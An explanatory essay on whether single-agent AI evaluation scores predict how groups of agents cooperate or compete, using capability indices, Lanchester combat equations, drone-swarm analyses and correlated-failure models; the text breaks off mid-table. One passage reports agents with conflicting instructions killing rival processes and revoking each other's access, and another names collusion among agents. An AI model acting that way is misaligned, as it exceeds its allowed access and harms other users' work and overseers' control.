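# Do Single-Agent Evaluations Predict What Happens When Many AI Systems Compete or Cooperate?

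## What single-agent evaluations measure, and what they are asked to predict

A single-agent evaluation is a test in which one AI model, alone with its tools, works through a fixed set of tasks and gets a score. Most of the figures that AI companies publish about their large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, come from such tests. But these companies and their customers increasingly run models in groups. Several copies may split a programming job, or one firm's purchasing program may bargain with another firm's sales program. People choose models for group work, and judge what a group could do, largely from single-agent tests, so whether those scores predict what happens in groups has some practical importance.

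### Models, agents and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys benchmarks including SWE-bench and OSWorld, neither of which contains other agents with aims of their own. SWE-bench, which the survey treats as representative for programming, gives the model a real problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model has to change the code to fix the problem, and automated tests decide whether the fix works. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a virtual desktop computer, which the model views through screenshots and operates by mouse and keyboard.

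A model is a trained network, and an agent is a running copy of a model with tools, instructions and a memory of its own. Zhu and colleagues distinguish agents from plain chatbots in five ways: agents act in a richer environment, take instructions from more sources than one human user (including other agents), get feedback from the environment as they go, perceive more than text, and have capabilities such as planning and lasting memory.

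In the original SWE-bench paper, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. It had only a simple search step to help it and wrote its fixes directly as text. Other researchers then built frameworks such as SWE-Agent, which gave models a terminal for searching and editing files, to improve results on the same tasks. A score on a test like this therefore measures a model together with the software around it, and that software can change when the model joins a group.

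One model can also run as many agents, because copying software costs little. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. A group of a hundred agents may therefore be a hundred copies of a single model with different instructions, and a benchmark table would have one row for all of them.

### How many scores become one number

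Once the good models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and its results are hard to compare with those of its harder successor. A capability index deals with this by combining a model's scores on many single-agent evaluations into one number. The example used here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, which includes 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have been tested on all of them, but enough have been tested on several that the overlaps show which benchmarks are harder.

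The method comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the difficulty of the benchmark on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the expected score rises around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

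Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark scores alone, and reports each capability with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values determine the scale for everything else.

The current highest index value is 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached on its release in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The formula for ARC-AGI gives both models expected scores above 99%, about half a percentage point apart, so the five-point lead on the index must come from harder benchmarks.

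How firm is the order at the top? Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves better than a one-in-four chance that the order is the other way round. Against Claude Fable 5.1 the probability is 99%. Even that near-certainty concerns the overall number only. An earlier breakdown by Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. (Astra's 166 there and 169 later are not a contradiction. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, and it recently changed the statistical method too.)

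Scores are about as close together on a rival index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on the firm's tests of robotics and of building interactive 3D scenes.

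Some of the index's limits directly affect forecasting. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI concedes that the index then overestimates the model. A highly specialised model can get a low score and still be very good in its own field. The index leaves out benchmarks scored by ratings, which are skill estimates based on wins and losses, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The formula also cannot take a score of exactly 100%, so 99.9% is entered instead. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on that choice. Presumably this matters most for the strongest models, which get most of the perfect scores.

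### Three outcomes to forecast

"What happens in a group" covers several outcomes, and a number that forecasts one of them might be useless for another.

On a shared-goal task, all agents gain or lose together. For example, five agents repairing one piece of software share a score based on whether it works. The outcome to forecast is the team's score.

In a mixed-motive task, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, several agents might each run a fishing fleet on the same lake. All of them want the fish to survive, but each would prefer that the others limit their catch. An agent that fishes harder may increase its own payoff this season while lowering the group's total. A more capable model might raise its own payoff, raise the group's, or raise its own by lowering the group's. Anyone who claims that a score predicts success on such a task has to specify which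 payoff they mean.

In a contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, or only one side can win, as when one agent attacks a computer network and another defends it. The outcome depends on the difference in ability between the sides. If both improve by the same amount, their index scores rise but the odds may not change, so one side's score alone can't predict who wins.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures into three types along similar lines. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers in a market keep prices up together. Recording who won and who lost would not reveal collusion, since the colluding agents may all do well.

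### What it means to predict

Someone choosing between models may only need the ranking, meaning whether the model with the higher solo score also does better in the group. A planner may need the size of the result, such as whether a team will finish 40% or 80% of a job. Someone deciding whether to pay for more agents needs the team gain, which is the group's score minus the score of one agent of the same model on the same tasks. Five agents usually use more computation than one, so the fairest comparison is compute-matched, meaning that the single agent may use as much computation as the whole group.

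Success at one of these forecasts does not guarantee success at another. Suppose every team scored exactly five points below a single agent running the same model. Solo scores would then rank the teams perfectly, and anyone who knew the gap could predict each team's score exactly, even though adding agents would always lower the score.

The correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of how closely two lists of numbers track each other. To calculate it, we multiply each model's difference from the average index score by its difference from the average team score, and add up these products over all the models. We then divide by the square root of (the sum of the squared index differences times the sum of the squared team differences), which keeps r between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 means no straight-line trend, and −1 means a falling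 line. R-squared is the share of the variation in team scores that the best-fitting straight line accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals r multiplied by itself, so an r of 0.5 means that the line accounts for a quarter of the variation.

Both figures depend heavily on which models go into the calculation. Here are ten invented models, with an index score for each and the percentage of shared tasks that a team of its copies solves:

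| Model | Index score | Team score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 12 |
| B | 130 | 20 |
| C | 140 | 33 |
| D | 150 | 38 |
| E | 160 | 47 |
| F | 168 | 58 |
| G | 169 | 62 |
| H | 170 | 57 |
| I | 171 | 63 |
| J | 172 | 60 |

Across all ten models, index scores predict team performance almost perfectly (r = 0.99, R-squared = 0.98). In any pair with one model from A to E and one from F to J, the model with the higher index score has the better team. Among the top five models alone, the correlation drops to 0.31 and R-squared to 0.10. The index orders six of their ten possible pairs correctly, compared with an average of five for random guessing, and J, which has the highest index score, has only the third-best team.

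The relationship between index and team score is the same in both calculations. The best straight line through all ten models rises by a little under one team point per index point, and it misses the real team scores by about two points on average in both the weak and strong halves of the table. A two-point error is small compared with the 40-point rise in the index from A to E, but the index rises by only four points from F to J, so the errors there are about as large as the differences the line should predict. Statisticians use the term range restriction when a correlation shrinks because the comparison includes only cases with similar values.

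Range restriction can weaken the correlation between capability and teamwork, so a high correlation across a wide range of models is little help to a buyer choosing among the top five. For the same reason, a low correlation among the top five doesn't show that capability is irrelevant to teamwork, and an estimate from only five models is very imprecise anyway.

Real index scores also have margins of error, unlike the invented ones. In Epoch AI's list of leading reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, as do those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the next model up, OpenAI's o3. Errors of that size make it even harder to compare models with neighbouring scores.

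### Three expectations

People who think about groups of AI systems have different expectations about whether single-agent evaluations predict how those groups behave. These expectations are partly compatible because they tend to concern different outcomes.

One expectation is that individual capability carries over to groups. Epoch AI comes closest to stating this when it says that the index, like an IQ test, should capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". Epoch makes no claim about teams there, but if group work is one more task, the expectation follows naturally. An agent that reasons well about code should also reason well about a colleague's message or a rival's next move, so models should rank in roughly the same order on team scores, payoffs and wins as they do on the index.

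Another view is that behaviour between agents is a separate property that needs its own tests, so two models with the same index score could behave very differently when working with other agents. Hammond and colleagues object that today's systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact. Agents that each serve their owner faithfully can still end up in conflict if the owners' interests diverge. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, and a group may acquire dangerous capabilities or goals that no member has. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for tests of how well models cooperate and whether they manipulate or collude, for open-ended simulations, and for studies of how well these tests and simulations match real deployments.

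The remaining expectation is that having many agents can make up for the limits of each one. *AGIs as collectives*, a 2020 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities), argues that even developers who train a single AGI will have strong incentives to run many copies of it and let them share what they learn. If the copies cooperate, "they will exceed the capabilities of any one of them". The essay draws an analogy with humans and chimpanzees, arguing that no single human was clever enough to take over the world and that doing so took millions of humans and a long cultural evolution.

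According to the essay, a human with a brain twice as large would also be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together, because the parts of one brain fit together more efficiently than two people do. But a group can change how it works together far more easily than anyone can redesign a brain. The essay therefore claims that many copies beat one copy. It is a bolder claim that many weaker agents can beat a few stronger ones, and assessing it requires a way to weigh numbers against quality. Under Lanchester's square law, from military theory, doubling a side's numbers adds as much strength as making each unit four times as effective.

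## Attrition models: how numbers trade against individual quality

M. Osipov and the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the square law independently during the First World War. Osipov published his version in a Russian military journal in 1915, and Lanchester published his in 1916. According to *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005), Lanchester had air combat in mind but first applied the idea to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar. Each man wrote an attrition model, a pair of equations that compute how two fighting groups shrink, given their numbers and the effectiveness of each unit. As of 2017, many of the US Army's combat simulations were still based on modified versions of these equations.

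The equations apply only to contests, not to shared-goal or mixed-motive tasks. If they held for AI agents, someone could calculate which side would win a contest by testing one agent from each side and counting the agents on both.

### The square law

Call the two sides A and B, and let the same letters stand for the number of units each side has left. Each A unit destroys a enemy units per minute, and each B unit destroys b. These rates are the units' effectiveness. If every unit can aim at any enemy, a side's losses per minute depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are:

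dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A's numbers change, and the minus sign means that they fall. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dB/dA = aA / (bB)

Multiplying out gives bB dB = aA dA. Integrating both sides gives ½bB² = ½aA² plus a constant, and after doubling and rearranging:

aA² − bB² = constant

Both terms shrink as units die, but the difference between them stays constant. If the difference is positive, only B can fall to zero, so A wins. MacKay calls aA² and bB² the fighting strengths of the two sides, so a side's strength is its units' effectiveness times the square of their number.

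Suppose 100 units of effectiveness 2 meet 200 units of effectiveness 1. The strengths are 2 × 100² = 20,000 and 1 × 200² = 40,000, so the larger side wins. The difference of 20,000 remains when the smaller side's last unit falls, so the larger side has √20,000, or about 141, units left.

The weak side wins even though both sides start with the same total firepower. Suppose a unit of effectiveness 1 destroys one enemy every 100 minutes. In the first minute, the 100 strong units destroy two weak ones, and the 200 weak units destroy two strong ones. But two units are 2% of the strong side and only 1% of the weak side, so the strong side loses firepower faster. After half an hour, about 47 strong units face 156 weak ones, and the weak side is destroying 1.6 enemies a minute while losing 0.9. The last strong unit falls after about 62 minutes.

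The square law holds only under fairly strict conditions. Every unit must be able to reach an enemy at all times, and two units must not waste their fire on the same target. Each unit must destroy one enemy at a time, and losses must build up gradually. A machine gun that cuts down a whole row of soldiers breaks these conditions, and so does a surprise attack that destroys half a fleet before it can fire back. The equations also leave out chance and allow fractions of a unit. This matters little with thousands of soldiers, but with five units on each side, luck could easily decide the fight. MacKay recommends a version with discrete rounds for small battles and exchanges of salvos, but it also leaves out chance.

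### The linear law

Lanchester thought ancient battles worked differently. When two lines of men with spears meet, each man fights one opponent at a time, and the men behind him wait. A bigger army has more men waiting but does not kill faster. Each side therefore loses men at a constant rate, and aA − bB stays constant. An army's strength is then its effectiveness times its numbers, rather than times the square of its numbers.

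Unaimed fire leads to the same law by another route. Artillery that shells a wood without seeing the enemy scores more hits when there are more guns, and also when there are more soldiers in the wood to hit. If both sides occupy areas of the same size, the equations become:

dA/dt = −kbAB

dB/dt = −kaAB

The constant k depends on the size of the area. Dividing one equation by the other cancels AB and leaves dB/dA = a/b, so aA − bB is again constant. An extra unit adds to its side's fire but also gives the enemy another target, which partly cancels the advantage of numbers. In general, strength is linear in numbers whenever the ratio of the two sides' loss rates does not depend on how many units either side has (MacKay).

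In the example, 2 × 100 equals 1 × 200, so under the linear law the two sides run out together. With the same forces, the larger side wins clearly under the square law, which assumes, unlike the linear law, that everyone can fight at once.

### What concentration buys

The square law also rewards a side for keeping its forces together. Suppose that the 200 weak units arrive as two groups of 100, and that the strong units finish off the first group before the second appears. In the first fight the strengths are 20,000 and 10,000. The strong side wins with a remaining strength of 10,000, which is about 71 units. The second group also has a strength of 10,000, so the second fight is an exact draw. Dividing the weaker units further makes things worse for them:

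| How the 200 weaker units arrive | Result under the square law | Result under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| All together | Weaker units win, about 141 left | Draw |
| Two groups of 100, one after the other | Draw | Draw |
| Four groups of 50, one after the other | Stronger units win, about 71 left | Draw |

MacKay proves that a force that fights in N equal groups, one after another, has only 1/N of the strength it would have if it fought together. In his example, which roughly matches the 1943 tank battle of Kursk, one side has twice as many tanks and the other has tanks that are three times as effective. The larger side wins a single battle because its strength is 4 to the other side's 3. If the more effective side can fight the larger side one half at a time, it wins with nearly 60% of its tanks left. Division isn't harmful in itself, because if both sides split in half and fight two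 identical battles at the same time, the outcome is the same as in one big battle.

A commander with many weak units should therefore bring them all into action as quickly as possible, and a commander with a few good ones should try to prevent that. One way is to spread out and hide, so that the enemy has to fire blindly and fights under the linear law. MacKay warns that if the enemy learns to aim, the dispersed units may be too far apart to help each other.

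If enemy fire falls on all types of unit in proportion to their numbers, a mixed force's strength is its average effectiveness times the square of its total number of units. Adding 100 weak units to the 100 strong ones from the example lowers the average effectiveness from 2 to 1.5 but raises the strength from 20,000 to 60,000. The weak units add their own fire and draw half of the enemy's fire away from the strong ones.

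This is why converting good units into an equivalent number of ordinary ones overstates a force's strength. MacKay gives the example of military courses in which 20 tanks, each counted as 30 soldiers, join 1,000 troops to make a force of "1,600 units". Squaring 1,600 gives a strength of 2,560,000. The rule for mixed forces gives only 1,632,000, because the enemy faces 1,020 targets rather than 1,600. Each tank has the firepower of 30 soldiers, but the enemy can remove all of it by destroying one target.

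The number of units that fight can also be well below the total, because some units may support the others. If a fighter's effectiveness is proportional to the number of supporters per fighter, the best division puts half of the force in support. If increasing supporters per fighter by 10% raises effectiveness by only about 5%, the best share in support falls to a quarter.

### How well the equations fit real fights

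Testing the model properly requires daily counts of each side's units, and few battles have left such records. MacKay lists detailed attempts for Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk. He concludes from other researchers' work on Kursk and the Ardennes that the model does not fit very well. He thinks this is to be expected, because nobody keeps accurate counts in the constant general slaughter that the square law describes, and a battle with good records was probably a series of smaller engagements.

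Bracken, an analyst who worked on the Ardennes campaign, used a more general model in which A loses bA^qB^p per minute and B loses aA^pB^q, with p and q estimated from battle records. A side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. This exponent is 2 when p = 1 and q = 0, which gives the square law, and 1 when p and q are both 1, which gives the linear law. Analysts who fitted these equations to various battles found what MacKay calls "an enormous variety" of best values. He concludes that such a model is of little use for predicting a particular battle.

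In one analysis of a range of battles, Hartley estimated p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, which makes the exponent 0.7. Doubling an army's numbers would then multiply its strength by about 1.6, compared with four under the square law. It would be rash to treat 0.7 as a law of war, because a large army rarely has all its troops in action at once, so the total may overstate the number that fought. Forecasts based on total numbers have the same problem.

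Robert Helmbold compared battles going back to 1600 and likewise found that the ratio of the two sides' numbers was a poor predictor of victory. A different quantity, the defender's advantage, correlated much better with who won. Calculating it requires both sides' strengths at the end of the battle as well as at the beginning, so it is more useful for explaining results than for forecasting them.

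The effectiveness figures have the same weakness. In Lanchester's equations, effectiveness is the rate at which a unit destroys a particular enemy in a particular fight. Analysts who fit the equations to Kursk estimate that rate from the losses there, not from the tank crews' scores on a practice range. So even a perfect fit would not show whether testing one unit alone could have predicted the rate beforehand, which is what someone with only single-agent evaluations would need to do.

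Animals offer cleaner tests, since biologists can stage fights and count the dead, but the results are mixed. The equations did fairly well for chimpanzees. Plowes and Adams tested the square law on deaths in fights between fire ants and did not confirm it, but Samuel Lymbery and colleagues confirmed it in 2023 for fights between Australian meat ants and Argentine ants. Lymbery's team also used a strategy game to test numbers against individual strength on open and complex battlefields, and concluded that complex battlefields favour strong soldiers over large armies. This is roughly what one would expect from the two laws, because all of a large army can surround its opponents on open ground, while obstacles and narrow passages leave much of it waiting behind, as in the ancient battles Lanchester described.

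Grouping can also affect the accuracy of the prediction. In the model, it makes no difference whether the basic unit is a soldier, a section of ten or a whole company, because the changes in numbers and effectiveness cancel out. MacKay points out that this is no longer true when members of a group protect one another, for instance by standing back to back in hand-to-hand fighting. A cluster of ten is then harder to destroy than ten separate soldiers, and counting the soldiers would not show the difference.

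Attrition models are easiest to apply to games, because the designer has fixed each soldier's hit points (how much damage it can take) and the damage it deals. A software agent has no hit points for an opponent to wear down, so a model's success in predicting game battles is weak evidence that it would predict contests between AI agents.

### The case for cheap mass

Military planners have recently returned to the square law because of drones. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette et al. (2026) offer a preliminary assessment of how AI will change the balance between quantity and quality. They find that quantity "could gain a significant edge" as uncrewed systems become cheaper and more capable.

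ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* robots, a press account, gives the arithmetic behind this, starting with a historical example. In 1945 Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs cancel that advantage, because three squared is nine. The RAND researchers apparently regard nine to one as about the largest quality advantage one could hope for against a sophisticated opponent. In their modern version, 300 superb autonomous jets meet 950 cheaper drones, and the drones win. By the square law, about 304 of the drones survive, but 900 drones, only 50 fewer, would have fought to a draw.

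Price makes the argument new. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that one J-20, a crewed Chinese fighter, costs as much as 4.7 robotic aircraft roughly comparable to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Robotic aircraft need no life support or pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles. In the past, a side that relied on numbers had to spend more in total to overcome better equipment, but with a price gap this large, it could field the bigger force and still spend less.

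The table below shows how much this result depends on the square law. It varies the exponent on numbers while keeping the ninefold advantage and the price ratio of 4.7 fixed. One of the exponents is 1.5, a compromise that some analysts of modern war use because both laws apply to some extent. The two fixed figures come from different pairs of aircraft, so combining them is only illustrative.

| Exponent on numbers | Cheap units needed per superior unit | Cost of the cheap force, relative to the superior one |
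|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 3 | 64% |
| 1.5 (compromise) | 4.3 | 92% |
| 1 (linear law) | 9 | 191% |
| 0.7 (Hartley's fit) | 23 | 491% |

The force of cheap units costs less than its opponent under the square law, about the same under the compromise, and about twice as much under the linear law. The battle record is not good enough to show which of the three applies to a future air war.

The phrase "nine to one" is ambiguous in the same way. ScienceBlog describes each jet as able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost. If that exchange rate held regardless of numbers, as the linear law assumes, 300 jets would destroy 2,700 drones before they were all lost, and a force of 950 drones would lose. The drones win only if nine to one is the rate when the two sides are equal in number, and the rate gets worse for the jets as the drones outnumber them by more. In the square-law version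 of the battle, the jets destroy on average about 2.2 drones for each jet lost.

There is a reason to doubt that it would get so much worse. MacKay considers a small, far superior force among a mass of weak enemies. The superior units have no trouble finding targets, while the weak ones cannot make their numbers tell. He describes the early part of such a battle as follows, with G for the superior units, R for the weak ones and R₀ for the number of weak ones at the start:

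dR/dt = −gGR/R₀

dG/dt = −rG

In the second equation, the superior side's losses depend on its own numbers and no longer on the enemy's, as if only one weak unit could fire for each superior unit. With 300 jets, 950 drones and a ninefold advantage for the jets, only 229 drones are left by the time the jets are down to 150. Even if every drone can fire from then on and the square law applies in full, the jets win with about 129 left. MacKay had a much larger imbalance than three to one in mind, and he warns that the superior side may lose in the end. Still, the winner in this example changes even though the aircraft and their starting numbers are the same.

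Chinese military writers have made a similar case for numbers. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026), written for the US Army War College, summarises an article on "winning by quantity" with drone swarms, published on March 17, 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The article cites the square law and argues that interconnected, intelligent drones can make full use of superior numbers. The connections matter because, under the square law, larger numbers bring this advantage only when all the units can fight at once. The article also argues that small, mass-produced systems can to some degree replace the pursuit of peak performance, which has raised the cost of developing, building and maintaining weapons.

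They say that winning by quantity depends on controlling costs, producing drones in large numbers and keeping units supplied with them. They also accept that combat effectiveness includes things that are hard to quantify, such as morale, command and training. Drones avoid part of this problem because they don't tire or suffer mental stress in a long battle, but people are still needed for strategic judgment, planning and handling sudden developments. McCauley, a former US intelligence officer, argues that if the PLA insists on human control, it may limit its drones' autonomy, which could reduce the swarm's impact. He also expects opponents to respond by spending more on cheap counters to drones, and each successful counter would lower the effectiveness figure in the Chinese calculation.

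RAND also limits the growing cost advantage of cheap systems to "some applications" and expects the most advanced and expensive platforms to keep important roles. Massing forces has also become dangerous. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, attributes this to cheap sensors and long-range weapons. He favours swarms and thinks they can restore the offensive, but only with a clear operational concept. His warning about massed forces is in tension with the square law, which rewards concentration. Units that crowd together can all fire at once, but they also give the enemy a dense target, and under unaimed fire halving the area a force occupies doubles its rate of loss.

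Burdette and his co-authors treat cyber attack and defence as a separate competition from quantity against quality. According to ScienceBlog's summary, they reason that attackers have the advantage because they need only one vulnerability among millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. They suggest that AI could help the defence most by writing software with fewer vulnerabilities, which would leave less to exploit however many attackers there are.

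## Where attrition models fail for software agents

Attrition models describe real battles only loosely, but soldiers and tanks do meet some of their conditions. A wrecked tank stays wrecked, and one crew's mistake doesn't make every other crew repeat it. Software agents are running programs, which undermines all the main assumptions behind the equations:

| Assumption of the attrition model | What happens with software agents |
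|---|---|
| A destroyed unit is gone for good | Its owner can restart or copy it until the computation runs out |
| Damage is gradual and adds up | One flaw or one fix can affect every copy at once |
| Units act independently | Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes |
| Effectiveness stays the same | Agents change tactics during the contest |
| The starting values determine the winner | A single lucky or unlucky event can settle the contest |

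### Losses that don't last

In Lanchester's equations, a side's numbers can only fall. But if someone stops a software agent, its owner can restart it or start another copy. The owner eventually runs out of computation, or of money to pay for it.

A small change to the equations shows how much this matters. Take the earlier battle between 100 strong units and 200 weak ones, in which the last strong unit fell after about 62 minutes. Suppose now that the units are agents that come back, on average, ten minutes after an enemy stops them, and that each side can run only as many agents as it started with. If A₀ and B₀ are those limits and s is the rate at which stopped agents return, the equations become:

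dA/dt = −bB + s(A₀ − A)

dB/dt = −aA + s(B₀ − B)

With a = 0.02, b = 0.01 and s = 0.1 per minute, the numbers settle at about 82 strong agents and 184 weak ones, and the fight never ends. The weak side can keep all the strong agents stopped only if a restart takes 50 minutes or more. At 50 minutes, 100 stopped agents return at two a minute, the same rate at which 200 weak agents stop them. So the result depends on the restart time, which the square law leaves out and single-agent evaluations don't measure.

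The strong side could also run out of money first, without ever losing a large share of its agents. In the ten-minute case, it restarts about 1.8 agents a minute, and the weak side restarts about 1.6. Each restart uses computation if the agent has to repeat lost work, and stronger models usually cost more to run.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict in which losses were temporary. Three agents had contradictory instructions for the same machine, and some wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, presumably because the processes kept coming back. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by revoking the others' access. This is closer to destroying an enemy, but having more agents offers little protection against it, because locking a shared account shuts out every agent that uses it.

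### One flaw in every copy

The square law also requires losses to build up gradually. Copies of one model have identical networks, so an input that makes one copy malfunction will probably do the same to the others. A fix can also reach every copy in one update. In both cases, the side's strength changes suddenly while the number of copies stays the same.

Military analysts have studied such jumps in forces that depend on computer networks. *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles* (Yildiz, 2014) works through a model by Harrison Schramm in which a cyberattack suddenly lowers one side's effectiveness. Blue and Red start with 1,000 units each and effectiveness of 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. Without the attack, Blue would win under the square law with about 632 units left. The attack cuts Blue's effectiveness to 0.05, and Red wins.

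At 0.05 against Red's 0.3, Blue needs more than √6, or about 2.4, times as many units as Red to win. It reaches that ratio when 667 of its units face 272 of Red's, so the attack has to come before then to reverse the result and let Red win.

Yildiz adds a repair that restores Blue's effectiveness. The square law normally keeps the difference between the two sides' strengths constant, but the outage reduces it by (B₁² − B₂²)(0.5 − 0.05), where B₁ and B₂ are Blue's numbers at the beginning and end of the outage. The difference starts at 200,000, so Blue wins if the outage reduces it by less than that. If the outage begins when Blue has 900 units, the repair must come before Blue falls to about 605. In Yildiz's own example, Blue wins after one outage and loses after another that lasts 30% longer.

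Other attacks spread from unit to unit. Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, combined attrition equations with the standard equations for epidemics, which divide a population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) members:

dS/dt = −ψSI

dI/dt = ψSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here ψ is the rate of spread and γ is the rate of recovery. The infection grows only while more than γ/ψ members are susceptible. In the combined model, infected units keep fighting, but less effectively.

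If ψ is 0.0002 and γ is 0.1, the threshold is 500 copies. A malicious message passed between agents would die out among 400 copies but spread among 1,000, so having more copies would be a weakness. This assumes that an agent in a larger group has more contacts. Draeger and Öttl (2018), in *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*, instead divide the rate of spread by the size of the force, so each unit has the same number of contacts however large the force is, and size alone doesn't make an outbreak more likely.

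Draeger and Öttl simulated 7,150 battles for each type of scenario, in which both sides could spread malware and repair their units. Malware reversed the result in a significant share of battles and tended to reduce the stronger side's advantage. Attackers did not always do best with the most aggressive malware, and defenders sometimes did better by not repairing at the earliest opportunity. The frequencies are weak evidence about real conflicts because they depend on input ranges that were mostly chosen subjectively.

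Their equations also raise the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered units to a power p separately and then add the results. With p = 2, a healthy force of 100 has a firepower of 100² = 10,000. Giving half of those units a protective patch cuts the force's firepower to 50² + 50² = 5,000, although a patch shouldn't affect how well a healthy unit shoots. This may partly explain why early repair sometimes did badly.

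These models answer the objection about gradual damage, and they allow units to recover from a cyberattack. But the cyberattack only weakens units, and those destroyed by ordinary weapons never return. The epidemic equations also describe a flaw that spreads from unit to unit. If every copy of an AI model has the same flaw from the start, an opponent who discovers it can use it against all of them at once, and Schramm's sudden shock describes that case better.

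### Copies that err together

Online debates about AI conflict have produced a simple game for comparing quantity with quality. Two players try to steal each other's coins. One has N simple agents, each of which takes one coin per round with probability p. The other has a single advanced agent, which takes C coins per round with probability q. On average, the simple agents take Np coins per round and the advanced agent takes Cq, so the simple agents do better when Np > Cq. Doubling N has the same effect on their average as doubling p, so in this respect the game resembles the linear law rather than the square law.

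Suppose that N = 100, p = 0.1, C = 20 and q = 0.5. Both players then take ten coins per round on average, but the advanced agent's results vary more. Their standard deviation is C√(q(1 − q)) = 10 coins, compared with √(Np(1 − p)) = 3 coins for the simple agents. This suggests different tactics. The player with the advanced agent can hope for a lucky early theft that leaves the opponent unable to pay for its agents, while the player with the simple agents can rely on small, steady thefts from many targets.

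The crowd's total is steady only if its agents succeed and fail independently. If their results have a correlation of r, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r. With r = 0.3, the factor is 30.7 and the standard deviation rises from 3 coins to about 16.6. The crowd still takes ten coins on average, but its results now vary more than the advanced agent's. A correlation of just over 0.1 would make them vary equally.

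*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models shared failure by giving all agents the same result with probability r and otherwise giving each its own. If we apply this model to the coin game with r = 0.3, the crowd takes about ten coins in 70% of rounds, nothing in 27%, and all 100 in 3%. It takes more than the advanced agent in only 38% of rounds, compared with about half if the agents are independent. So correlation can change who is likely to win a round without changing the averages.

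The game also makes the strong assumptions that nothing is hidden, everyone notices an attempted theft, and all agents think at about the same speed. Hidden information would probably help the advanced agent, which could set more complicated traps, although a crowd would be useful for scouting. The comparison of Np with Cq also leaves out the cost of running the agents.

In a fuller version of the game, each agent has an Elo rating, as chess players do, and cooperating agents add their ratings together. Adding the ratings doesn't work because only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Two agents rated 1,000 would count as 2,000 and beat an agent rated 1,500 about 95% of the time. Subtracting 500 from every rating doesn't change any agent's skill, but the pair would then count as 1,000 against an opponent rated 1,000, and its chance of winning would drop to 50%.

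#### The effective number

A group's effective number is the number of independent agents that would give the same reliability as the larger, correlated group. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are right, where each is right with probability p:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r)

For n independent agents, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r). Statisticians have long used this formula for survey samples in which people from the same household or village answer alike. For the 100 simple agents with r = 0.3, n is 100/30.7, or about 3.3 independent agents.

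| Number of agents | Effective number, r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
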